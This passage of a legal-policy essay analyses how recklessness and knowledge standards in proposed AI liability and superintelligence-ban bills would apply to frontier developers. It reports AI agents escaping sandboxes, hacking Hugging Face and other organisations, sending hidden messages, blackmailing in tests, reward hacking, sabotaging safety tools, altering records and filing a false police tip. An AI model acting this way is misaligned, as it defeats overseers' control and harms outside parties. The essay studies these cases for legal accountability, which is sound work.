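Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, on February 4. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with computing that cost more than $100 million, so a model could be covered because of its cost even if it fell below California's compute threshold.

Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not "intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also result from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something that would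 be a crime for a human, "with no meaningful human intervention". If a hacker used a model to shut down a power grid, the harm would fit neither description, so the victims could sue the developer under ordinary law.

In an ordinary injury suit, the victim usually has to prove only negligence. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. Under the bill, victims could sue the developer for negligence if the attack seriously injured 50 people, but not if it seriously injured 200 and the developer had published its documents.

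A supporter could reply that only the largest claims threaten to bankrupt a developer, and that the shield gives developers a reason to publish their safety plans. But the largest claims come from the accidents a state should most want to prevent, and a developer that doesn't have to pay for carelessness has less reason to spend money on care.

The protocol need only give a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for critical harm, what results would concern it, how it reduces the risk and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a developer could publish a weak protocol, follow it until the model's release and still qualify. The transparency report must summarize the test results and the developer's response. The developer may redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

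The bill also deems a developer to have "complied with subsection (a)" if it has a similar protocol and either agrees to be bound by the EU's requirements or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. Subsection (a) contains the recklessness test as well as the publication duties, so a reckless developer could argue that signing the agreement was enough to comply with both. A court would probably reject this argument, since the provision seems meant to replace only the publication duties.

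The bill doesn't define "recklessly", and Illinois law offers two possible meanings. The state's criminal code requires a conscious disregard of the risk. In injury suits, Illinois courts often use a related standard, "willful and wanton" conduct, which can include failing to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. A developer that never tested its model would probably keep the shield under the criminal meaning but could lose it under the civil one. The civil meaning would be better, because the criminal one rewards a developer for not testing its model.

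The frontier AI law Illinois enacted in 2026 requires safety frameworks, while SB 3444 would let a developer choose whether to publish in exchange for the shield.

### The federal ban on dangerous traits

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). One definition covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the other covers AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

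It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

A further ban covers "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six traits on the bill's list. Reason's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identify five of them:

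- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or added help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably subverting shutdown commands. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives this as an example of a dangerous ability the bill would ban.

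The ban applies to deployment inside a company as well as to release, so unlike the Texas law, it would cover a dangerous model that a company uses but never releases.

None of these traits depends on what the developer wants or knows, so S. 5493 is a capability ban. The developer's mental state matters later, when a court decides whether to punish someone. Reason reports that the criminal penalties "reach reckless violations, not just intentional ones". Export control also considers mental state at the punishment stage, but it reserves prison for willful violations, and willfulness is much harder to prove than recklessness.

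*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives the maximum penalty for a person as 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force it to dissolve. The summary applies these penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. An attempt normally requires purpose, so a recklessness standard covers many more people, including a manager who hopes that a trait won't appear.

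The summary compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a company that sets out to build superintelligence, but it fits a reckless company less well because, unlike a nuclear weapon, a model's dangerous ability can arise without its developer intending it.

### A 5% chance

If S. 5493 passed, it would probably end the Illinois shield, because SB 3444 would stop applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements. Applying each bill separately to the same decision shows most clearly how they differ.

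Suppose the federal pause has ended and a chartered developer is halfway through a large training run. Tests on the unfinished model suggest a 5% chance that the final version will be able to help design a biological weapon. The managers read the test results and continue training.

| What happens next | Illinois SB 3444 | Federal S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| The trait doesn't appear | No critical harm, so the shield isn't needed | No violation of the trait ban |
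| The trait appears, and the model stays in the lab | No critical harm, so the shield isn't needed | Violation, and a crime if the managers were reckless |
| The trait appears, and a customer uses the released model to kill 300 people | Victims can sue only if the developer was reckless or failed to publish | Violation, and a crime if the managers were reckless |

Under the federal bill, the managers' guilt depends partly on luck. They make the same decision on the same evidence in every row, but they violate the trait ban only if the trait appears. Criminal law often works this way. If two drivers speed and one kills a child, only that driver faces a manslaughter charge. To punish the risk-taking itself, Congress would have to make it a crime to continue training after such a warning.

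If the trait appears, the test report proves that the managers were aware of the risk. The parties would then argue in court about whether a 5% risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The law sets no percentage, because the answer depends on what might go wrong and why the person took the chance. A surgeon may take a 5% risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but someone who loads one bullet into a 20-chamber revolver and fires it at a friend as a joke is plainly reckless, though the risk is the same.

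Prosecutors would argue that Congress banned the trait because of what it could lead to, so even a small chance of producing it was too large. The managers would point to the medical research the model was meant to help and to the locks on the laboratory door. Their defense would be much weaker if they had ignored an easy precaution, such as removing detailed virology papers from the training data.

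The 5% figure is harder to interpret when a developer trains many models. If it starts 20 runs, each with an independent 5% chance of producing the trait, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A court that looked at each run separately might excuse every one, even though the developer was more likely than not to break the law across all 20.

The 5% estimate also stops mattering once the developer tests the finished model. If the tests find the trait and the developer keeps the model anyway, it knowingly possesses a banned system, and prosecutors no longer need to prove it was reckless about the earlier risk.

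Illinois's SB 3444 concerns recklessness in causing the critical harm, so the court would instead consider how likely the managers thought a catastrophe was. Suppose they believed that, if the model had the ability, there was a 1 in 50 chance that someone would get past its safeguards and carry out a mass killing. Given the 5% chance that the model had the ability, the overall risk they accepted was 1 in 1,000. A jury might still find that reckless, given the number of lives at stake, but the developer would have a better defense than against the federal charge.

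The timing of the tests also matters. If the developer released the model after its final tests had confirmed the ability, it knowingly took a 1 in 50 risk that it would struggle to justify. If the final tests had failed to detect the ability, the developer would probably keep the shield.

The developer might also argue that the killer caused the deaths and that its model only enabled them. SB 3444 makes this argument possible because it defines a critical harm as one that the *model* "caused or materially enabled", but removes the shield only if the *developer* recklessly "caused" it. On a strict reading, a developer that recklessly enabled a massacre would keep its protection. Even if the shield failed, the victims would still have to win an ordinary lawsuit, because SB 3444 doesn't create a new right to sue.

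### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar rely heavily on recent accidents. In their September announcement, they said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of AI escaping human control and hacking into other companies' systems. The case they describe at greatest length involved more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

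These accidents are a good argument for banning traits. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so a law that required purpose would not have applied. A law triggered by the ability to hack would have applied before the attack, if someone had found the ability in time.

The sponsors also want to hold the companies to their own promises. They cite statements by Meta that it would "stop development" and by OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology got ahead of their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

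Some people at the companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

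### Would the ban cover today's models?

Reason magazine mainly objects that the bill would ban AI systems for what they could do, whether or not they have caused harm. That objection also applies to every other capability threshold and to the ban on possessing unregistered smallpox virus, so it isn't decisive. The magazine's more specific complaints are stronger.

Leading models already have some of the prohibited abilities. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list of banned traits. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research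 and development. Lawyers could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" it, without that qualifier.

*Reason* seems right that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors might not mind, since they want development to stop. But they have presented the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on everything else near the frontier, and Casar said it would not pause all AI systems. A ban on possessing any model with a listed trait goes much further. It would not end when the new department issued its rules, and it could apply to a university that downloaded an openly published model with hacking skills.

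It would also make the recklessness standard largely redundant for those models. A developer that had read the sponsors' press release would find it hard to say that it was merely running a risk, since the sponsors had said that its models already qualified.

Reason also objects that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build better ones, but never defines it. The listed traits are vague too. For example, the ability to deceive humans, read literally, covers a program that bluffs at poker. If the six traits are only examples, almost any improvement, such as a longer memory, would count as one that "could lead to" superintelligence.

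Courts sometimes tolerate vague wording in a criminal law because the required mental state protects people who didn't realize they were doing wrong. A recklessness standard gives less protection than a knowledge standard would. Suppose an engineer suspects that a model might count as deceptive but can't find out because nobody has defined the term. The engineer has already noticed a risk, so a prosecutor can call continuing the work conscious disregard.

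Even some people who worry about superintelligence have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

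In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement and might win some Republican votes. It would avoid the arguments over deception and hacking, but its drafters would have to write the definition that S. 5493 leaves out.

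## Proving what a frontier developer knew or intended

A case under either recklessness bill could depend on whether managers had read a test report. Smugglers and Lafarge's executives created much of the evidence against themselves by trying to hide what they were doing. A frontier developer that sees nothing wrong with its work has less reason to hide it, and its engineers log nearly everything about a training run.

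### Aiming, expecting and discovering

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each end up with a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Alder wanted that ability and trained for it. Birch wanted a better assistant for biologists, but each of its earlier models had been better with viruses than the last. Before training, an internal forecast put the chance that the next one could guide a novice at 95%. Cedar had no forecast and found the ability when it tested the model after training.

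Alder acted with purpose. Birch had knowledge under the export rules' "high probability" standard, though its lawyers could argue that 95% falls short of practical certainty. Cedar had no such knowledge when it started training. Criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind to exist at the time of the act, so a ban on knowingly training such a model would cover any training Cedar did after the tests but not its first run. A ban on knowingly possessing or releasing the model would apply from the day Cedar learned the results.

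Developers sometimes announce what they expect. In a February 2026 post quoted by SOFX (2026), Anthropic wrote that when it released Claude Opus 4.5, "we knew future models would be close to" its threshold for autonomous AI research. This is good evidence that the company expected to approach the threshold, but not that it expected to cross it. The same post announced a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, which would help Anthropic argue that it had not disregarded the danger.

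### Indirect intent

Some legal systems treat a near-certain side effect as intended, which lawyers call indirect or oblique intent. In the textbook example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the cargo. He may hope that the passengers survive, but he knows they almost certainly won't. In *R v Woollin* (1998), Britain's highest court held that a jury may find intent to kill or seriously injure if that result was virtually certain and the defendant realized it. The Model Penal Code classifies this state of mind as knowledge, so an American law that requires purpose would not cover it.

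Whether a court could find intent in Birch's case depends on which outcome its managers are said to have intended. If they were virtually certain that the model would learn to help make viruses, an English court could find that they intended it to have that ability. The court could find that they intended an attack only if they were also virtually certain that someone would carry one out.

A developer that measures how often a failure occurs can be nearly certain that it will happen again. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in adversarial experiments where the model could not solve the task without escaping (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). If each run is independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 300 more such runs is 1 − 0.985^300, or about 99%. Anthropic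 could therefore foresee an attempt with near certainty, but an attempt does no harm if the environment is well sealed.

The doctrine of indirect intent is too broad for a ban on intending to give a model a dangerous ability. If a model skilled with vaccines is always skilled with viruses too, every honest developer of a vaccine model who understands this would count as intending both skills. A legislature that wanted to include indirect intent would do better to ban intending the harm rather than the ability, or to excuse developers with adequate safeguards.

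### What each kind of record can prove

Training data is strong evidence of purpose when someone chose it to teach a model a dangerous skill, for example if Alder's staff collected thousands of laboratory protocols for making viruses more contagious. A general scrape of the internet is much weaker evidence, even if it contains some of the same protocols. Data can also affect a model in ways the developer didn't expect. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests and blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil. The company worked this out afterward, so the presence of that text is weak evidence of what it wanted. A decision to put virology papers back after filtering them out would be much more revealing, because somebody had already recognized the danger.

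Reward design shows which behavior the training encouraged. If Alder rewarded its model for more contagious viruses, it would struggle to explain those viruses as a side effect. But a reward can encourage behavior that its designers never wanted. OpenAI found that some of its agents had received rewards after exploiting security flaws to cheat on their tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that a November 2025 Anthropic experiment produced a model that sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. A prosecutor would therefore need to show that someone had seen the bad behavior earning rewards and left the reward unchanged.

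Dangerous-capability evaluations are usually the best evidence of knowledge, because they have dates and scores. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that testing itself shows awareness, citing the "thousands of hours" of red-team testing that Meta put its celebrity chatbots through before launch. That testing shows Meta thought the chatbots might misbehave, which is enough for foreseeability, but not that it expected any particular harm. The result therefore matters more than the decision to test. Even then, a good score on a written exam about viruses doesn't establish that a model can help a novice in a real laboratory.

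A system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, shows what the company knew by the date of publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, covers safety tests, reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating) and a detailed assessment of misalignment. Prosecutors would also want the drafts, which might show that someone had removed an alarming result. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so publishing a card without that result could itself violate the law.

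In a safety framework, a company sets out in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond. A company that listed help with viruses as a reason to stop can't easily argue later that the risk was trivial. But a framework can also be evidence of care. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them, which shows both that it was aware of a possible danger and that it acted on it.

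Internal messages are often the only direct evidence of purpose, and they show who had read a test result and when. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee's statement about a matter within their job can generally be used against the company. But engineers joke and speculate, so a single message about "building a bioweapon machine" would need supporting evidence from the training data. Companies can usually withhold confidential requests for legal advice, but they can't protect an existing test report by sending it to a lawyer.

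Compute records prove when a run started, how large it was and who approved it, but not what the model learned. They are mainly useful for putting the other evidence in chronological order, for example by showing that Cedar kept training for six weeks after its tests found the ability. Outsiders rarely have these records. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identifies only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under California's law as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

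Staff can explain what the records meant to the people who made them. An engineer could testify that everyone in a meeting understood "the biology problem" to mean viruses. Defense lawyers will look for a reason the witness might lie, such as a grudge or a plea deal, so testimony is most convincing when it matches a document.

### How a company comes to know something

A company has no mind, so the law attributes its employees' states of mind to it. In American federal law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee, even a junior one, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces this rule to a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad.

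Proving what a company knew is harder when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several smaller checks at once. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, and the appeals court approved that instruction. It reasoned that companies divide up information and should not escape liability because of it.

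Later courts have been wary of adding up knowledge this way. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let the government combine pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who had never spoken to each other to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The court also pointed out that the Bank of New England jury had heard other evidence of the bank's willfulness.

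The disagreement matters for AI companies because they split research among many teams. Suppose one Cedar team knows that the model can help make viruses, another knows that its safeguards are failing, and a third knows that it will be released on Friday. If a court combines the teams' knowledge, Cedar knows that it is about to release a dangerous model without working safeguards, but if the court requires one person who knew all three facts, Cedar may not have that knowledge.

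Britain attributes crimes to companies through their senior managers. Prosecutors used to have to prove the crime against someone who was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director, which made large companies hard to convict. Since 2023, a company has been guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule to crimes generally. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, so a head of research would probably qualify but a tester would not. If a tester's report goes no higher than a middle manager, the rule doesn't help the prosecutor.

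### What OpenAI and Anthropic knew

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains unusually detailed evidence about who knew what. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but that on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The leaders handling that incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Within days, agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day.

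Before the attack, some OpenAI employees knew that agents had got past their restrictions, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knew the agents would attack another company. A court could find that OpenAI knew its agents kept escaping if it combined what the May team, the June staff and the July leaders knew. The case against OpenAI would be much weaker if the court required that a single person knew of the repeated escapes. The staff who saw the alert and judged it harmless look more negligent than reckless, though that depends on what they saw.

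OpenAI wrote in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The sentence Axios quotes from the technical report uses "could have". Plaintiffs would prefer "should have", because it comes close to admitting negligence. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and other attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its documents.

After July 20, OpenAI knew what its agents could do to another company and roughly why. It would find it much harder to defend its conduct if a second attack happened under similar conditions. It paused some training, and in September it told Mills it would resume training its most capable models only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

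Anthropic's incidents are closer to Cedar's case. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither it nor its testing partner realized that they did. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found all three incidents the next day and notified the organizations on July 27.

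Before the review, Anthropic had the evidence in its files, but apparently nobody had noticed it, so the company didn't have knowledge in the ordinary sense. The speed of the search still supports an argument for negligence, since the company found in two days what it had missed for up to three months. Greg Casar, the congressman behind the federal superintelligence bill, wrote to ask when Anthropic had learned of each incident (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, his office complained that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it beforehand. A warning to the right person could turn a negligence case into a recklessness case.

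Anthropic's understanding changed after the review. On July 30, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it called Claude's actions "misaligned". When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic could then no longer assume that correcting the models' false belief would be enough. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some training.

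Another disclosure came almost twelve weeks after the incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, and that Anthropic told the police on October 7. A court would need the date an employee first read the transcript to judge whether the company was slow to find the tip or slow to report it.

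### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report relied on more than two dozen sources, who said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that staff were debating whether to train new ones at all.

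Anonymous quotes in a news article would prove little in court, so prosecutors would need the test results or testimony from the employees. With that evidence, they could show that people inside the companies were aware of a serious risk before November 24. This is the sort of awareness that recklessness requires, but it is not knowledge that a catastrophe will happen, and the employees disagree about whether the problem is fixable.

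Some employees also said that executives didn't realize how severe the risks had become. A defense lawyer could use this to argue that the decision-makers did not consciously disregard the risks. The article weakens that defense for conduct after its publication, because both companies responded to it and their leaders can't plausibly deny having heard that their staff had doubts. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which would make it hard for the company to argue later that it had thought internal use was harmless. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, which would help it argue that it had taken the risk seriously.

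### When no person reads the result

The evidence so far depends on an employee eventually reading the result. Suppose instead that Cedar's AI agents run its tests overnight, find that the model can help make a virus, save the result in a file and start the next round of training. No employee opens the file. Under present law, a company can know something through an employee but not through an AI system. In each of its four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that its target was real and continued the attack, but its recognition did not give Anthropic that knowledge.

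Courts have already judged a program's actions by what a person knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but works badly for an agent that plans its own experiments, because the person who started it may have known only that it would do research.

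Companies can't have people read every transcript. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute each, reading them would take about 4,000 people a year of full-time work, so companies must rely on software to choose which transcripts people read.

Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an AI system's goal-directed behavior as evidence of the intent of the people behind it, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their standard of care. Safety design is useful evidence because people choose which monitors to install. OpenAI, for example, found that its monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if it had been running on those tests. The system's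 goals are riskier evidence of intent, since OpenAI's agents spent days pursuing an attack that nobody at the company appears to have wanted.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, worries that AI agents will commit crimes for which no one is responsible, because neither users nor developers can predict what the agents will do. He would make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, which would remove the need to prove what they knew or intended.

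A less drastic option is to treat a company as knowing what its monitoring system has flagged after a fixed time. OpenAI has an internal rule that could serve as a model. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could presume knowledge after a similar period, much as a notice letter establishes what an exporter knows. The law would have to allow for false alarms, and it could tempt companies to monitor less.

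Anthropic has described tests in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. An agent's summary is therefore weak evidence without the original logs, whether the company or the prosecutor relies on it.

### Reporting deadlines and whistleblowers

Reporting duties give the state a dated record of what a developer knew. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start that period, so a developer there has less room to delay reporting by keeping an investigation open.

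The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. ZwillGen's summary is broader, covering behavior that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably have to meet the deception definition to count as an incident, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it does.

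SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state, normally every three months, any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This provision is the most relevant to the models in the November report. A developer can't deny knowing what is in a report it has sent to the state. The California Legislature exempted the risk summaries, along with incident and whistleblower reports, from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will get anonymized annual summaries of incidents, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

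In August, Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's managing director of US law and policy, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate (LawAI, 2026). The incidents support his view, since Anthropic found its own only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. A reporting duty alone wouldn't have revealed them sooner, because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed them.

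Whistleblowers can report what a company has noticed and kept quiet. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. But the law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who designs rewards for coding tasks might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

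Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This may be the law's most useful provision for proving knowledge, because a tester's warning reaches people above middle management, whose knowledge counts as the developer's under almost any rule. The RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

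### Grading the evidence

The grades below show how well each kind of evidence would prove Alder's, Birch's or Cedar's actual state of mind, assuming prosecutors could get complete records.

| Evidence | Alder aimed at the ability | Birch expected it | Cedar discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Strong: staff collected protocols for making viruses | Weak: ordinary biology papers | Weak: ordinary biology papers |
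| Reward design | Strong: points for more contagious viruses | Weak: points for correct answers in biology | Weak: points for correct answers in biology |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Medium: they show success but not motive | Strong: scores rose with each earlier model | Strong, from the date someone read the results |
| System cards | Weak: Alder would leave out its aim | Medium: they confirm the earlier scores | Strong, from the date of publication |
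| Safety frameworks | Weak: Alder may have written one for show | Medium: they show that Birch considered the ability dangerous | Medium: they show what Cedar had promised to do next |
| Internal messages | Strong: the founders discuss their goal | Strong, if the forecast reached whoever approved the run | Strong: they show who read the results and when |
| Compute records | Medium: they show heavy spending on virus tasks | Medium: the run began after the forecast | Medium: training continued after the tests |
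| Staff testimony | Strong, if documents support it | Medium: staff may disagree about how sure they were | Medium: it helps show who understood the results |

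## How a developer could avoid the trigger

Most evidence of what a developer knew comes from tests and messages about them, so a developer can avoid creating that evidence by not testing. Suppose a fourth company, Dogwood, releases a large model without checking whether it can help make a virus. Dogwood has no alarming test score, and its managers never met to discuss one. If a law applies only to developers that know their model is dangerous, skipping the test looks like the safest legal strategy.

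### Willful blindness

American courts respond to this strategy with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The leading case, Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), was a dispute over a deep fryer patent.

The French company SEB had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents. It didn't tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product, which Pentalpha then sold to American companies. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent until April 1998, when it learned that SEB had sued one of its customers.

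The Supreme Court ruled for SEB in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published in full. The Court held that the law on inducing infringement requires knowledge, and that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant meets two conditions:

- The defendant believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

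A lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court found this too weak, because willful blindness has to be worse than recklessness. It still upheld the verdict, because Pentalpha's chief executive knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings, and the justices could think of no reason for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to deny knowledge later.

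Birch, the company whose forecast gave a 95% chance of a dangerous ability, would meet both conditions if its managers canceled the virus test to avoid seeing the result. If they never scheduled the test, their lawyers could argue that doing nothing is not a deliberate action. Dogwood would probably avoid the trigger even if its managers suspected a dangerous ability, because a suspicion of, say, 10% is not a belief in a high probability.

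The doctrine also doesn't cover developers who honestly fail to look for a danger. A small company might build a model for designing pesticides without anyone there considering that it could design nerve agents. A recklessness standard could cover Dogwood's managers, because they were aware of a risk, but only negligence or strict liability could cover the pesticide company.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, wrote that willful blindness "is not knowledge", since a person can see a high probability of something and still conclude that it isn't so. He also suggested that blame might depend on why someone stayed ignorant. That point is fair for AI, because a developer could have a good reason to skip a test, such as the danger of having staff follow a model's instructions for making a virus. Kennedy thought legislatures should decide such questions. An AI law could do so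 by defining knowledge, as the export rules do.

A developer might also replace a model that has failed a test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using a different one (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If the law requires knowledge about a particular model, the failed test does not count as knowledge about its untested successor. Willful blindness addresses this fairly well, because the old model's results are good evidence that managers expected the new one to have the same ability.

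### What economists say about looking for bad news

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analyzed whether liability gives people a reason to investigate the risks they create. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he found that strict liability leads people to investigate as much as society would want, because they pay for the harm whether or not they looked. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only how careful the injurer was or also whether the injurer should have investigated.

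A duty to disclose can discourage testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models a firm that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers become somewhat suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it found a problem or never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, testing is worth less to the firm because it must publish bad news too, so fewer firms test. Either rule can be better for society. Under strict liability, the choice of rule doesn't matter because customers know they will receive compensation for any harm.

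This economic model only partly fits dangerous AI, because most victims of an engineered virus would not be the developer's customers. Customers would have less reason to punish a developer for its silence, so the developer would face even less market pressure to test. The reporting duties in AI laws could therefore discourage testing unless the law also requires it.

### When testing pays

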